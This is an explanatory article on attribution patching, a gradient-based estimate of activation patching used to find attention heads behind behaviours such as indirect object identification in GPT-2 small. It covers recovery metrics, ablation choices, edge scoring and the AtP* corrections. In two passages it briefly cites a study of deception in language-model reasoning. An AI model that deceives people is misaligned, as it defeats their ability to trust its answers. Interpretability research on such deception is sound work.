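# Attribution patching: finding and testing small sets of attention heads behind a behaviour

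## Attention heads, prompt pairs and patching

Attribution patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It estimates how much each part of a language model contributes to a particular behaviour. It approximates activation patching, a slower, exact measurement in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, while attribution patching estimates the contributions of all parts with a single backward pass. This difference motivates *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). Researchers use the estimates to draw up a shortlist, often of a few attention heads, and then test the shortlist with activation patching.

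### What an attention head does

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

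Layers contain two kinds of component. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own. An attention head carries information from one position to another, and each layer has several heads side by side. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that remains a common test bed, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. Elhage and colleagues write a head's output in three steps:

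$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the matrix $W_V$ extracts the information that the head can carry from it. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over the positions $j$ and set how much each position contributes to position $i$. The matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result, $h_i$, to the stream at position $i$. Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer.

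After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Patching studies commonly measure this logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.

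### The running example

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

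Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads, active at the end of the prompt, use that signal to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative name movers, which push the output away from the name they attend to.

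Patching needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one key detail. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. Both have the same length, opening names and grammar. Heads that respond to English text, or that raise the logits of all names, therefore do much the same thing in both runs, so copying their outputs from one run to the other changes little. The logit difference is "Mary" minus "John" for both prompts, so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

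### Activation patching and recovery

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the outputs of its heads.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one head's output with the stored clean one, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new logit difference.

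The run that supplies the activation is the donor, and the run that receives it is the recipient. Repeating the third step for each head gives a map of the whole model. Implementations differ in what they overwrite. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), the patch replaces the mixture $r_i$ at chosen token positions, just before the multiplication by $W_O$, whereas Zhang and Nanda patched each head at every position at once. In both cases, later components receive an altered residual stream, so their outputs may change, and the measured effect includes those changes.

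Recovery expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −1.2. The patch has closed 1.8 of the 6-point gap, a recovery of 0.3. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference.

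Real values can fall outside that range. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, patched single heads of GPT-2 small at the last position of IOI prompts and found recoveries of 1.02 for head 9.9, 0.32 for 9.6, 0.11 for 10.0 and −0.54 for 10.7. Wang and colleagues classify 10.7 as a negative name mover, which fits the sign better than Munigety's label of backup head. The three positive values add up to 1.45, so single-head recoveries are not shares of a fixed total. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain more generally that a single-head patch also picks up interactions, meaning the extent to which that head's effect depends on the state of other components. They prove that this extra term grows with the distance between the clean and patched activations and nearly vanishes where the model behaves almost linearly between them.

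Averaging also needs care, because one prompt can produce an enormous ratio when its denominator is close to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had this problem with a similar ratio for the IOI circuit, where some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the per-prompt ratios gave substantially higher figures than averaging the numerator and denominator first and then dividing.

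### Sufficient heads and necessary heads

Denoising copies a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour while the other inputs to the computation stay corrupted. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to interpretability for non-experts, treats a successful patch as evidence of causal sufficiency in the context of the corrupted run. Noising is the reverse experiment, which copies a corrupted output into the clean run. *HydraHead* (2026) uses noising and treats a large drop in the logit difference as a sign that the head is necessary.

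Patching clean activations into the corrupted run and patching corrupted activations into the clean run can lead to different conclusions about the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using a toy circuit in which two components feed a third. Suppose the two components are heads A and B. If they form an AND gate, the model answers "Mary" only when both supply their clean output. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run then has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but patching a corrupted A into the clean run stops the model from answering "Mary". If they form an OR gate, either head's clean output is enough, so patching a clean A into the corrupted run restores the answer, and patching a corrupted A into the clean run has no effect.

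| How A and B combine | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Nothing recovers | The behaviour breaks |
| OR | The behaviour recovers | Nothing changes |

So an experiment in one direction can miss every head in an important gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole circuits and add a third case, in which contributions sum and experiments in either direction find them. They point out that most circuit discovery methods rely on noising, so they are prone to overlook OR gates. In the models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

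Studies have found this kind of redundancy in practice. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied Pythia-1B on classification prompts whose examples carry misleading labels. Patching in the outputs of four heads from a matched control prompt recovered 87.6% of the gap, and patching the best single head recovered 16.7%, yet no single head was necessary. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring part of the second attention layer was sufficient for a copying task, but that layer was not necessary because the first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream. On IOI, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers that take over when a researcher knocks out the regular ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing an important head would show only the remaining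 30%.

The order of the layers also complicates tests of sufficiency. A late head's stored output can include the work of earlier components, because the head has already read their clean outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the next position and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but denoising the early head alone does not, even though the circuit cannot work without that head.

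A patch might also succeed by a route that the model never uses on ordinary text, since the recipient ends up with a combination of activations that no real prompt produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. It is less clear how often this misleads researchers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test for such false successes by planting hidden pathways in four models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. When they applied the test to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task for one kind of intervention, an optimised search that deliberately excluded the main causal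 directions. Their interventions replaced the whole residual stream at a position, not single heads, and the test is unreliable when each neuron stays in its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Despite these limits, the result is fairly reassuring for ordinary patching in small models.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt. Resample ablation is therefore the same operation as corrupted-to-clean patching.

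Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for IOI because zero is an arbitrary value and the results were noisy. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation would remove. The researchers instead replaced a head's output with its mean over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave the bag to". One name occurs twice in every ordinary IOI prompt, so a mean over those prompts would have preserved this information, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

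Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies between prompts. Whether that is desirable depends on what the researcher counts as the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who take that as given. They also found a case where the choice changes which circuit is correct. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only information about token positions. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same on every prompt. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to fail on this model and a second compiled one, but they recovered the circuits perfectly when Miller and colleagues scored them against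 the resample version.

### How the corruption and the metric set the question

The corrupted prompt has a similar influence. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) even says that it essentially defines the task. Early studies corrupted prompts in different ways. In an influential 2022 study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the token encodings, while others swapped words. Zhang and Nanda systematically compared the two approaches and favoured swapping.

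Their IOI results show why. On clean prompts, the name movers give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces the same pattern with the names exchanged, so the circuit still works but returns the other name. Noise splits the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference under swapping (1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49). Noise also makes head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful.

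The choice of which words to swap also affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John", as in the running example, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, almost every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote a guide based on such observations. Swapping the repeated name for the other name traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Replacing it with a third name, as in "John and Mary … Alice", traces only whether a name is repeated. They advise making narrow changes when searching for heads and using a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit.

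Both papers recommend the logit difference as the metric. It excludes heads that raise the logits of all names equally, since they leave the difference unchanged. Probability can miss heads that suppress the right name, because it cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the detection threshold was a drop of 0.027. Patching head 11.10, a negative name mover, changed the probability by only −0.022, so the head was detected with the logit difference but not with probability.

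The logit difference can also be misleading. If a patch damages the model so that it gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits, the logit difference goes from −3 to 0, and the recovery formula gives a score of 0.5 even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately, to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

### The procedure in outline

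A good recovery score on the prompts that served to find the heads is weak evidence by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, asks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. That last part can fail even for heads that pass the others, as the title of *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) announces. Separate data help with the earlier steps; *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), for instance, selected heads in one model on one batch of prompts and validated them on the next. A full study runs as follows:

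1. Rank all heads by attribution score, the gradient estimate of each head's patching effect averaged over the discovery prompts.
2. Verify the leading heads by activation patching, singly and together.
3. Choose how many to keep, using separate validation prompts.
4. Compare the chosen set with controls, such as random heads and donors with scrambled content.
5. Test the same heads on held-out tasks, which played no part in the ranking or in the choice of size.

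## Estimating every head's effect from one gradient

Nanda introduced the gradient estimate in *Attribution Patching*, based on work from early 2022 at the AI company Anthropic. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that researchers had used similar approximations since 2016 to decide which parts of a neural network they could delete.

### The derivation

Take one head and one prompt pair. Let $f(a)$ be the metric on the corrupted prompt when a researcher sets the head's output to $a$ and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the head's output is $a_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $a_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted run, the exact effect of patching is

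$$\Delta = f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The second term is the metric of the unpatched corrupted run, but the first requires a new run for each head. A Taylor expansion approximates it using only information from the corrupted run:

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) = f(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$ lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the head's output changes, including changes that pass through later layers. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the attribution patching estimate:

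$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the head's output. Otherwise it has an error, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split into a quadratic term and a smaller remainder. The quadratic term grows with the square of the change in activation. Halving the change therefore halves the estimate but cuts this part of the error to a quarter, so the approximation works better for small changes.

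Each head has its own function $f$, but all these functions start from the same point, the unpatched corrupted run. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, works backwards from the output to find the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate value. Attribution patching uses the gradients for the model's activations, rather than the weight gradients used in training, and one backward pass gives these gradients for all heads.

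### The algorithm and a worked example

For each prompt pair, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every head's output at every position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store the same outputs and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from that metric and store its gradient with respect to every head's output.
4. For each head, subtract the corrupted output from the clean one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

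This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. The fourth step is simple arithmetic on stored numbers.

Suppose a head's output consists of only two numbers. It is (1.0, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.9) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (2, −1). The difference between the outputs is (0.8, −0.4), so the estimate is

$$0.8 \times 2 + (-0.4) \times (-1) = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0$$

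The second number contributes positively because the patch lowers it, and lowering it raises the metric. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, patching this head is estimated to raise the logit difference from −3 to −1, a recovery of 2.0/6, or one third. If an actual patch raised it to −1.2, as in the earlier recovery example, the estimate would be 0.2 too high.

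### Which scores add up

A dot product is a sum, so a researcher can split a score into parts or add several scores together. A head's score across all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. These totals estimate the effect of patching all the parts together, because heads in the same layer do not take one another's outputs as input. For example, if two heads in layer 9 have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the estimate for patching both is 2.5. The exact joint effect may still differ from the sum of the exact individual effects, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the combined change.

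Scores from different layers do not sum to the total change in the metric, even in a linear model. Suppose an early head outputs a number $a$, a later head takes $a$ as input and outputs $b = 2a$, and the metric is $a + b$. In the corrupted run, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, so the metric is 0. In the clean run, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so the metric is 3.

The early head has a score of 3, because raising $a$ by 1 adds 1 to the metric directly and 2 through the later head. The later head has a score of 2. The scores sum to 5, but patching both heads moves the metric by only 3. Each score is exact on its own, but the sum double-counts the influence that passes through the later head. A researcher therefore cannot add up the scores of the top ten heads to predict the effect of patching them together.

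### Scoring connections instead of heads

Edge attribution patching avoids this double counting by scoring connections between components. An edge runs from the output of an earlier component to the input of a later one. Nanda described the idea and tried it on IOI, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into an algorithm for finding circuits. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

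$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = (h_u^{\text{clean}} - h_u^{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} m$$

Here $h_u$ is the output of $u$, $x_v$ is the input that $v$ reads from the residual stream, and $m$ is the metric. The gradient includes only the influence that passes through $v$. Since $x_v$ is the sum of all earlier outputs, a small change in any of them has the same effect on $v$ as an equal change in $x_v$. The same gradient therefore applies to every edge into $v$, and one backward pass still gives the gradients for the whole model.

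In the example above, the edge from the early head to the output has a score of 1 and the edge from the later head to the output has a score of 2. The two scores add up to 3, the full gap.

Attribution patching avoids more runs for edges between heads than for the heads themselves. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of a head in one layer and a head in a later layer. Each pair has three edges, because the earlier head can affect the later head's queries and keys, which determine its attention weights, and the values that it copies. Exact patching therefore needs 28,512 runs, one for each edge, before counting any edges that involve MLPs.

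Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the average size of their scores and kept the highest. They compared the results with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges by activation patching, on three tasks for which researchers had already mapped a circuit by hand. Edge attribution patching matched the hand-mapped circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC matched best on the third. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, so the comparison measures agreement with earlier researchers more than accuracy. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than edge attribution patching alone on one of the tasks.

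The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients, an average of gradients taken at several points between the two runs. The simpler version for heads is still used. For example, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, applied attribution patching to find task-specific heads in models that process both images and text.

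### Taking the gradient from the clean or the corrupted run

The gradient should come from the recipient, the run that the researcher would patch. Nanda mainly estimates the effect of copying clean activations into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient from the corrupted run. Syed et al. and Kramár et al. estimate the effect of the reverse patch, so they take the gradient from the clean run and multiply it by the corrupted activation minus the clean one. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in language-model reasoning, likewise takes the gradient from the deceptive continuation, into which the patch copies activations from an honest one.

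The choice of run matters for the same reason as in activation patching. Suppose heads A and B each output 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. An AND gate computes $AB$, whose derivative with respect to A is $B$. An OR gate computes $A + B - AB$, whose derivative is $1 - B$. In the corrupted run, where B is 0, head A therefore has a score of 0 in the AND gate and 1 in the OR gate. In the clean run, where B is 1, the gradient is 1 for the AND gate and 0 for the OR gate. Activation patching would give the same results. The gradient estimate therefore misses the same heads as activation patching, and a more accurate estimate would still miss them.

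Accuracy may also depend on the direction of the patch. Kramár and colleagues tested an improved version of attribution patching on IOI and found that it performed notably worse for clean-to-corrupted patches than for the reverse, though they had no satisfactory explanation. Anyone who ranks heads with clean-to-corrupted estimates should therefore check some of those estimates by direct patching.

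Taking the gradient in the clean run doesn't work if the metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some studies use to measure how far the patched model's probabilities are from those of the clean run. In the unpatched clean run this divergence is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every head gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

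A third option is to take the gradient halfway between the two activations. For a quadratic function, the midpoint gradient gives the exact effect, while the gradients at the two ends err by equal amounts in opposite directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two approaches for patches that replace a model's whole state. On mirrored sets of prompts, the starting-point gradient's error was about twice the midpoint gradient's and had the opposite sign. But the midpoint differs for every head, so the method loses its main advantage, which is that a single backward pass from an ordinary run covers all the heads.

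### Where to read a head's output

A researcher can read a head's output either before or after the multiplication by $W_O$. Both give the same score. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the output after the multiplication, the chain rule makes the gradient before it $W_O^\top g$, and

$$(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corr}}) \cdot W_O^\top g = (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}}) \cdot g$$

Reading the output before the multiplication is usually easier. In GPT-2 small, a head's output has 64 numbers at that point and 768 afterwards. Most implementations also join the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, so they never compute each head's final contribution separately. Kramár and colleagues read the output before the multiplication. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, patches heads at the same point.

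Researchers can score a head's queries, keys or values to answer narrower questions, such as whether the head matters because of where it attends or what it copies. For queries and keys, the estimate also treats the head's own softmax as linear, and this approximation can fail when an attention weight is saturated (very close to 0 or 1). Scoring the head's output avoids this error because both outputs come from actual runs and only the layers after the head need approximating.

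Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 query heads each, and every group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention weights and output, so the model has 1,024 separate outputs to score. But the gradient for a shared key or value combines the influence of four heads, so a researcher cannot assign the score to any one of them. Some implementations copy the shared keys and values for each query head. A score for one copy then describes a single head, but patching the original would change all four.

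### Averaging over prompts

Researchers average the estimates over many prompt pairs, and the result depends on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. If a head has an effect of +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half, taking absolute values first gives 2, while taking them after averaging gives 0.

Kramár and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the estimated effects. They found that positive and negative effects often cancel across IOI prompts, and worried that this cancellation, combined with estimation errors, would hide important heads. They did not measure how much taking absolute values helped.

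Taking absolute values also stops noise from averaging out. If a head's estimates vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average absolute value is about 0.4, the same as for a head with a steady effect of +0.4 on every prompt. Absolute values also put name movers and negative name movers in the same list, although they have opposite effects on the answer. Computing both the signed and the absolute average takes little compute, and a large gap between them identifies heads whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt.

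### Averaging over positions

Scores of opposite sign can also cancel within one prompt when they are summed over positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the example of a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is 0, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking even though it may be the most important connection. Summing can also rank a connection with small scores at many positions above one with a large score at a single position.

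To see how common cancellation is, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI twice, once taking absolute values after summing scores over positions and once taking them before. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

| Share of edges kept | Difference between the two methods | Difference between data subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
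| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

Whether cancellation is an error depends on the patch the researcher plans to make. If the patch will replace a head's output at every position, the signed sum is the correct first-order estimate, and a head whose effects cancel does have little net effect. The sum is misleading when the researcher wants to know whether a head is important at any particular position.

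Haklay and colleagues' remedy, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention carries information between positions. For these, it replaces a single query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change by the gradient. On a year-completion task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-agnostic ones and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction follows from the definition of a circuit, since a position-agnostic circuit must include an edge at every position to use it at one.

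Prompts of different lengths complicate this approach, because the fifth token may be a subject in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues use a "schema" that labels spans of text by their role, so "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The method adds up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. Circuits found using schemas that a language model wrote and applied were about as faithful as those found using human-made schemas.

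The two prompts in a pair also need matching positions, since the formula subtracts one activation from the other. IOI pairs have them by design. When the honest continuation was shorter than the deceptive sentence, *The Point of No Return* added more honest sentences until there were enough tokens, then paired the tokens in order. The paired tokens may have little in common, so the score can include differences unrelated to honesty.

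### How much time the estimate saves

Nanda estimated that attribution patching reduces compute 30,000-fold for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The model has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 in total, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes.

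Most of this saving comes from comparing against patching each head separately at every position. Patching each head at all positions at once takes only 1,200 forward passes, which reduces the saving to 300-fold. Nanda acknowledges that the larger figure is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch whole heads first and then examine only the important ones by position.

Exhaustive activation patching is often practical for ranking whole heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so it needs 1,024 patched forward passes per prompt pair, or about 100,000 passes for 100 pairs. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a processor would finish in about five and a half minutes with 20-token prompts and about four and a half hours with 1,000-token prompts. Patching every head at every position of the longer prompts would take around half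 a year.

Gradient estimates are therefore most useful for long prompts, large sets of prompts, individual positions, edges and neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Even then, they use the estimates only to decide what to patch first. Estimating the effects of all 1,024 heads in a model and then patching the top 50 takes about as much compute per prompt pair as 54 forward passes.

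A backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass because it requires keeping the forward pass's intermediate results. Published estimates of compute also count backward passes differently. Zhang and Wang count one per head for attribution patching, whereas Nanda counts one for all heads together.

### How well the estimates match activation patching

Nanda compared the two methods on IOI in GPT-2 small by plotting the estimated effects against the exact ones. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP. They were poor for the residual stream, though the overall pattern was still recognisable. The head scores recovered the broad outline of the known IOI circuit.

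Size explains much of this pattern. A single head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so replacing its output is a small change, while replacing the whole stream is a large one. Transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. The gradient through this step is zero for any change in the direction of the stream itself. This matters little for a head, whose output usually points in some other direction, but it ruins the estimate for the whole stream, even near the end of the model, where Nanda had expected an almost perfect match. The first MLP in GPT-2 small appears to extend the token encodings. Because tokens are discrete, there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between one token's encoding and another's.

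Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant when computing gradients. Kramár and colleagues analysed this change in a toy model consisting only of the rescaling step. It helped when the clean and corrupted vectors were more than 60 degrees apart but generally made the estimate worse when they were close together. It therefore suits the residual stream better than individual heads.

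Nanda's comparison covers one task in one small model, and the results are plots without summary statistics. Later results are more mixed. Zhang and Wang compared the methods in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On a factual recall task, the rank correlation between estimated and exact head effects (Kendall's tau, for which 1 means identical order) ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the 20 heads with the highest estimates included 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. The missing head, 4.11, had the seventh-largest exact effect but only the 27th-largest estimate.

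Results for edges and layers can be worse. On a task that involved completing documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects of edges explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was 0.089, which was not statistically significant. The published comparison shows effects for layers rather than single heads, so it does not contradict Nanda's result, but it does mean that good agreement in GPT-2 small does not guarantee good agreement in another architecture.

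The researcher uses activation patching to check only the heads on the shortlist. They will therefore catch an unimportant head that got a high score, but will never test an important head whose score was too low to make the list.

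## When the gradient estimate is wrong, and how it is corrected

An important head with a low score is a false negative. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes, saturated attention and cancelling effects. They developed an improved method, AtP\*, to address both.

### Saturated attention

A head's softmax turns attention scores into attention weights. When the score of only one position changes, the weight on that position follows a sigmoid curve:

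$$A = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $s$ is the position's score relative to the other positions' scores. The curve is steep around $s = 0$, where the weight is 0.5, and nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose $s$ is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a researcher copies the corrupted query into the clean run. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. A query that is essential to the behaviour may therefore rank near the bottom.

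The gradient estimate is accurate for the reverse patch, which copies the clean query into the corrupted run. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated change is +0.84, close to the true +0.88. The estimate fails when the attention weight is saturated in the run that receives the patch.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

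1. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that the patch would produce.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights from them.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of attention to the position in the example, the corrected estimate is −0.88 × 2 = −1.76, while the uncorrected estimate is −0.04.

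Keys take more work to correct, because a single key affects the attention weights of every later position. Recomputing the softmax at each of those positions, separately for each key, would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score in a softmax multiplies all the other weights by a common factor, so the new weights can be calculated from the old ones with simple arithmetic. With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

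On a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country, attribution patching in Pythia-12B gave low estimates for many queries and keys with large effects. These were often in heads where the patch changed the attention weights a lot. The correction removed most of these false negatives.

### Cancelling effects

A head can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of 1.0 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.9, because a later head compensates. The total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the indirect effect as −0.99 and the total as 0.01, which is ten times too small.

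GradDrop, the second component of AtP\*, disrupts the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Run the usual forward passes and store the activations.
2. Run a backward pass that sets the gradient through the first layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, and compute every component's score.
3. Repeat the backward pass for each of the other layers.
4. Combine the absolute values of each component's scores.

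For a model with $L$ layers, if $\hat{\Delta}_\ell$ is the score with layer $\ell$ blocked, the combined score on one prompt pair is

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{\Delta}_\ell|$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but the divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect too.

Suppose the head in the example belongs to a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is (1.0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence. In a 24-layer model the score would be about 0.05, which is still five times the original estimate and may be enough to put the head on the shortlist. The combined score is never negative, so it does not show whether a head helps or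 hurts.

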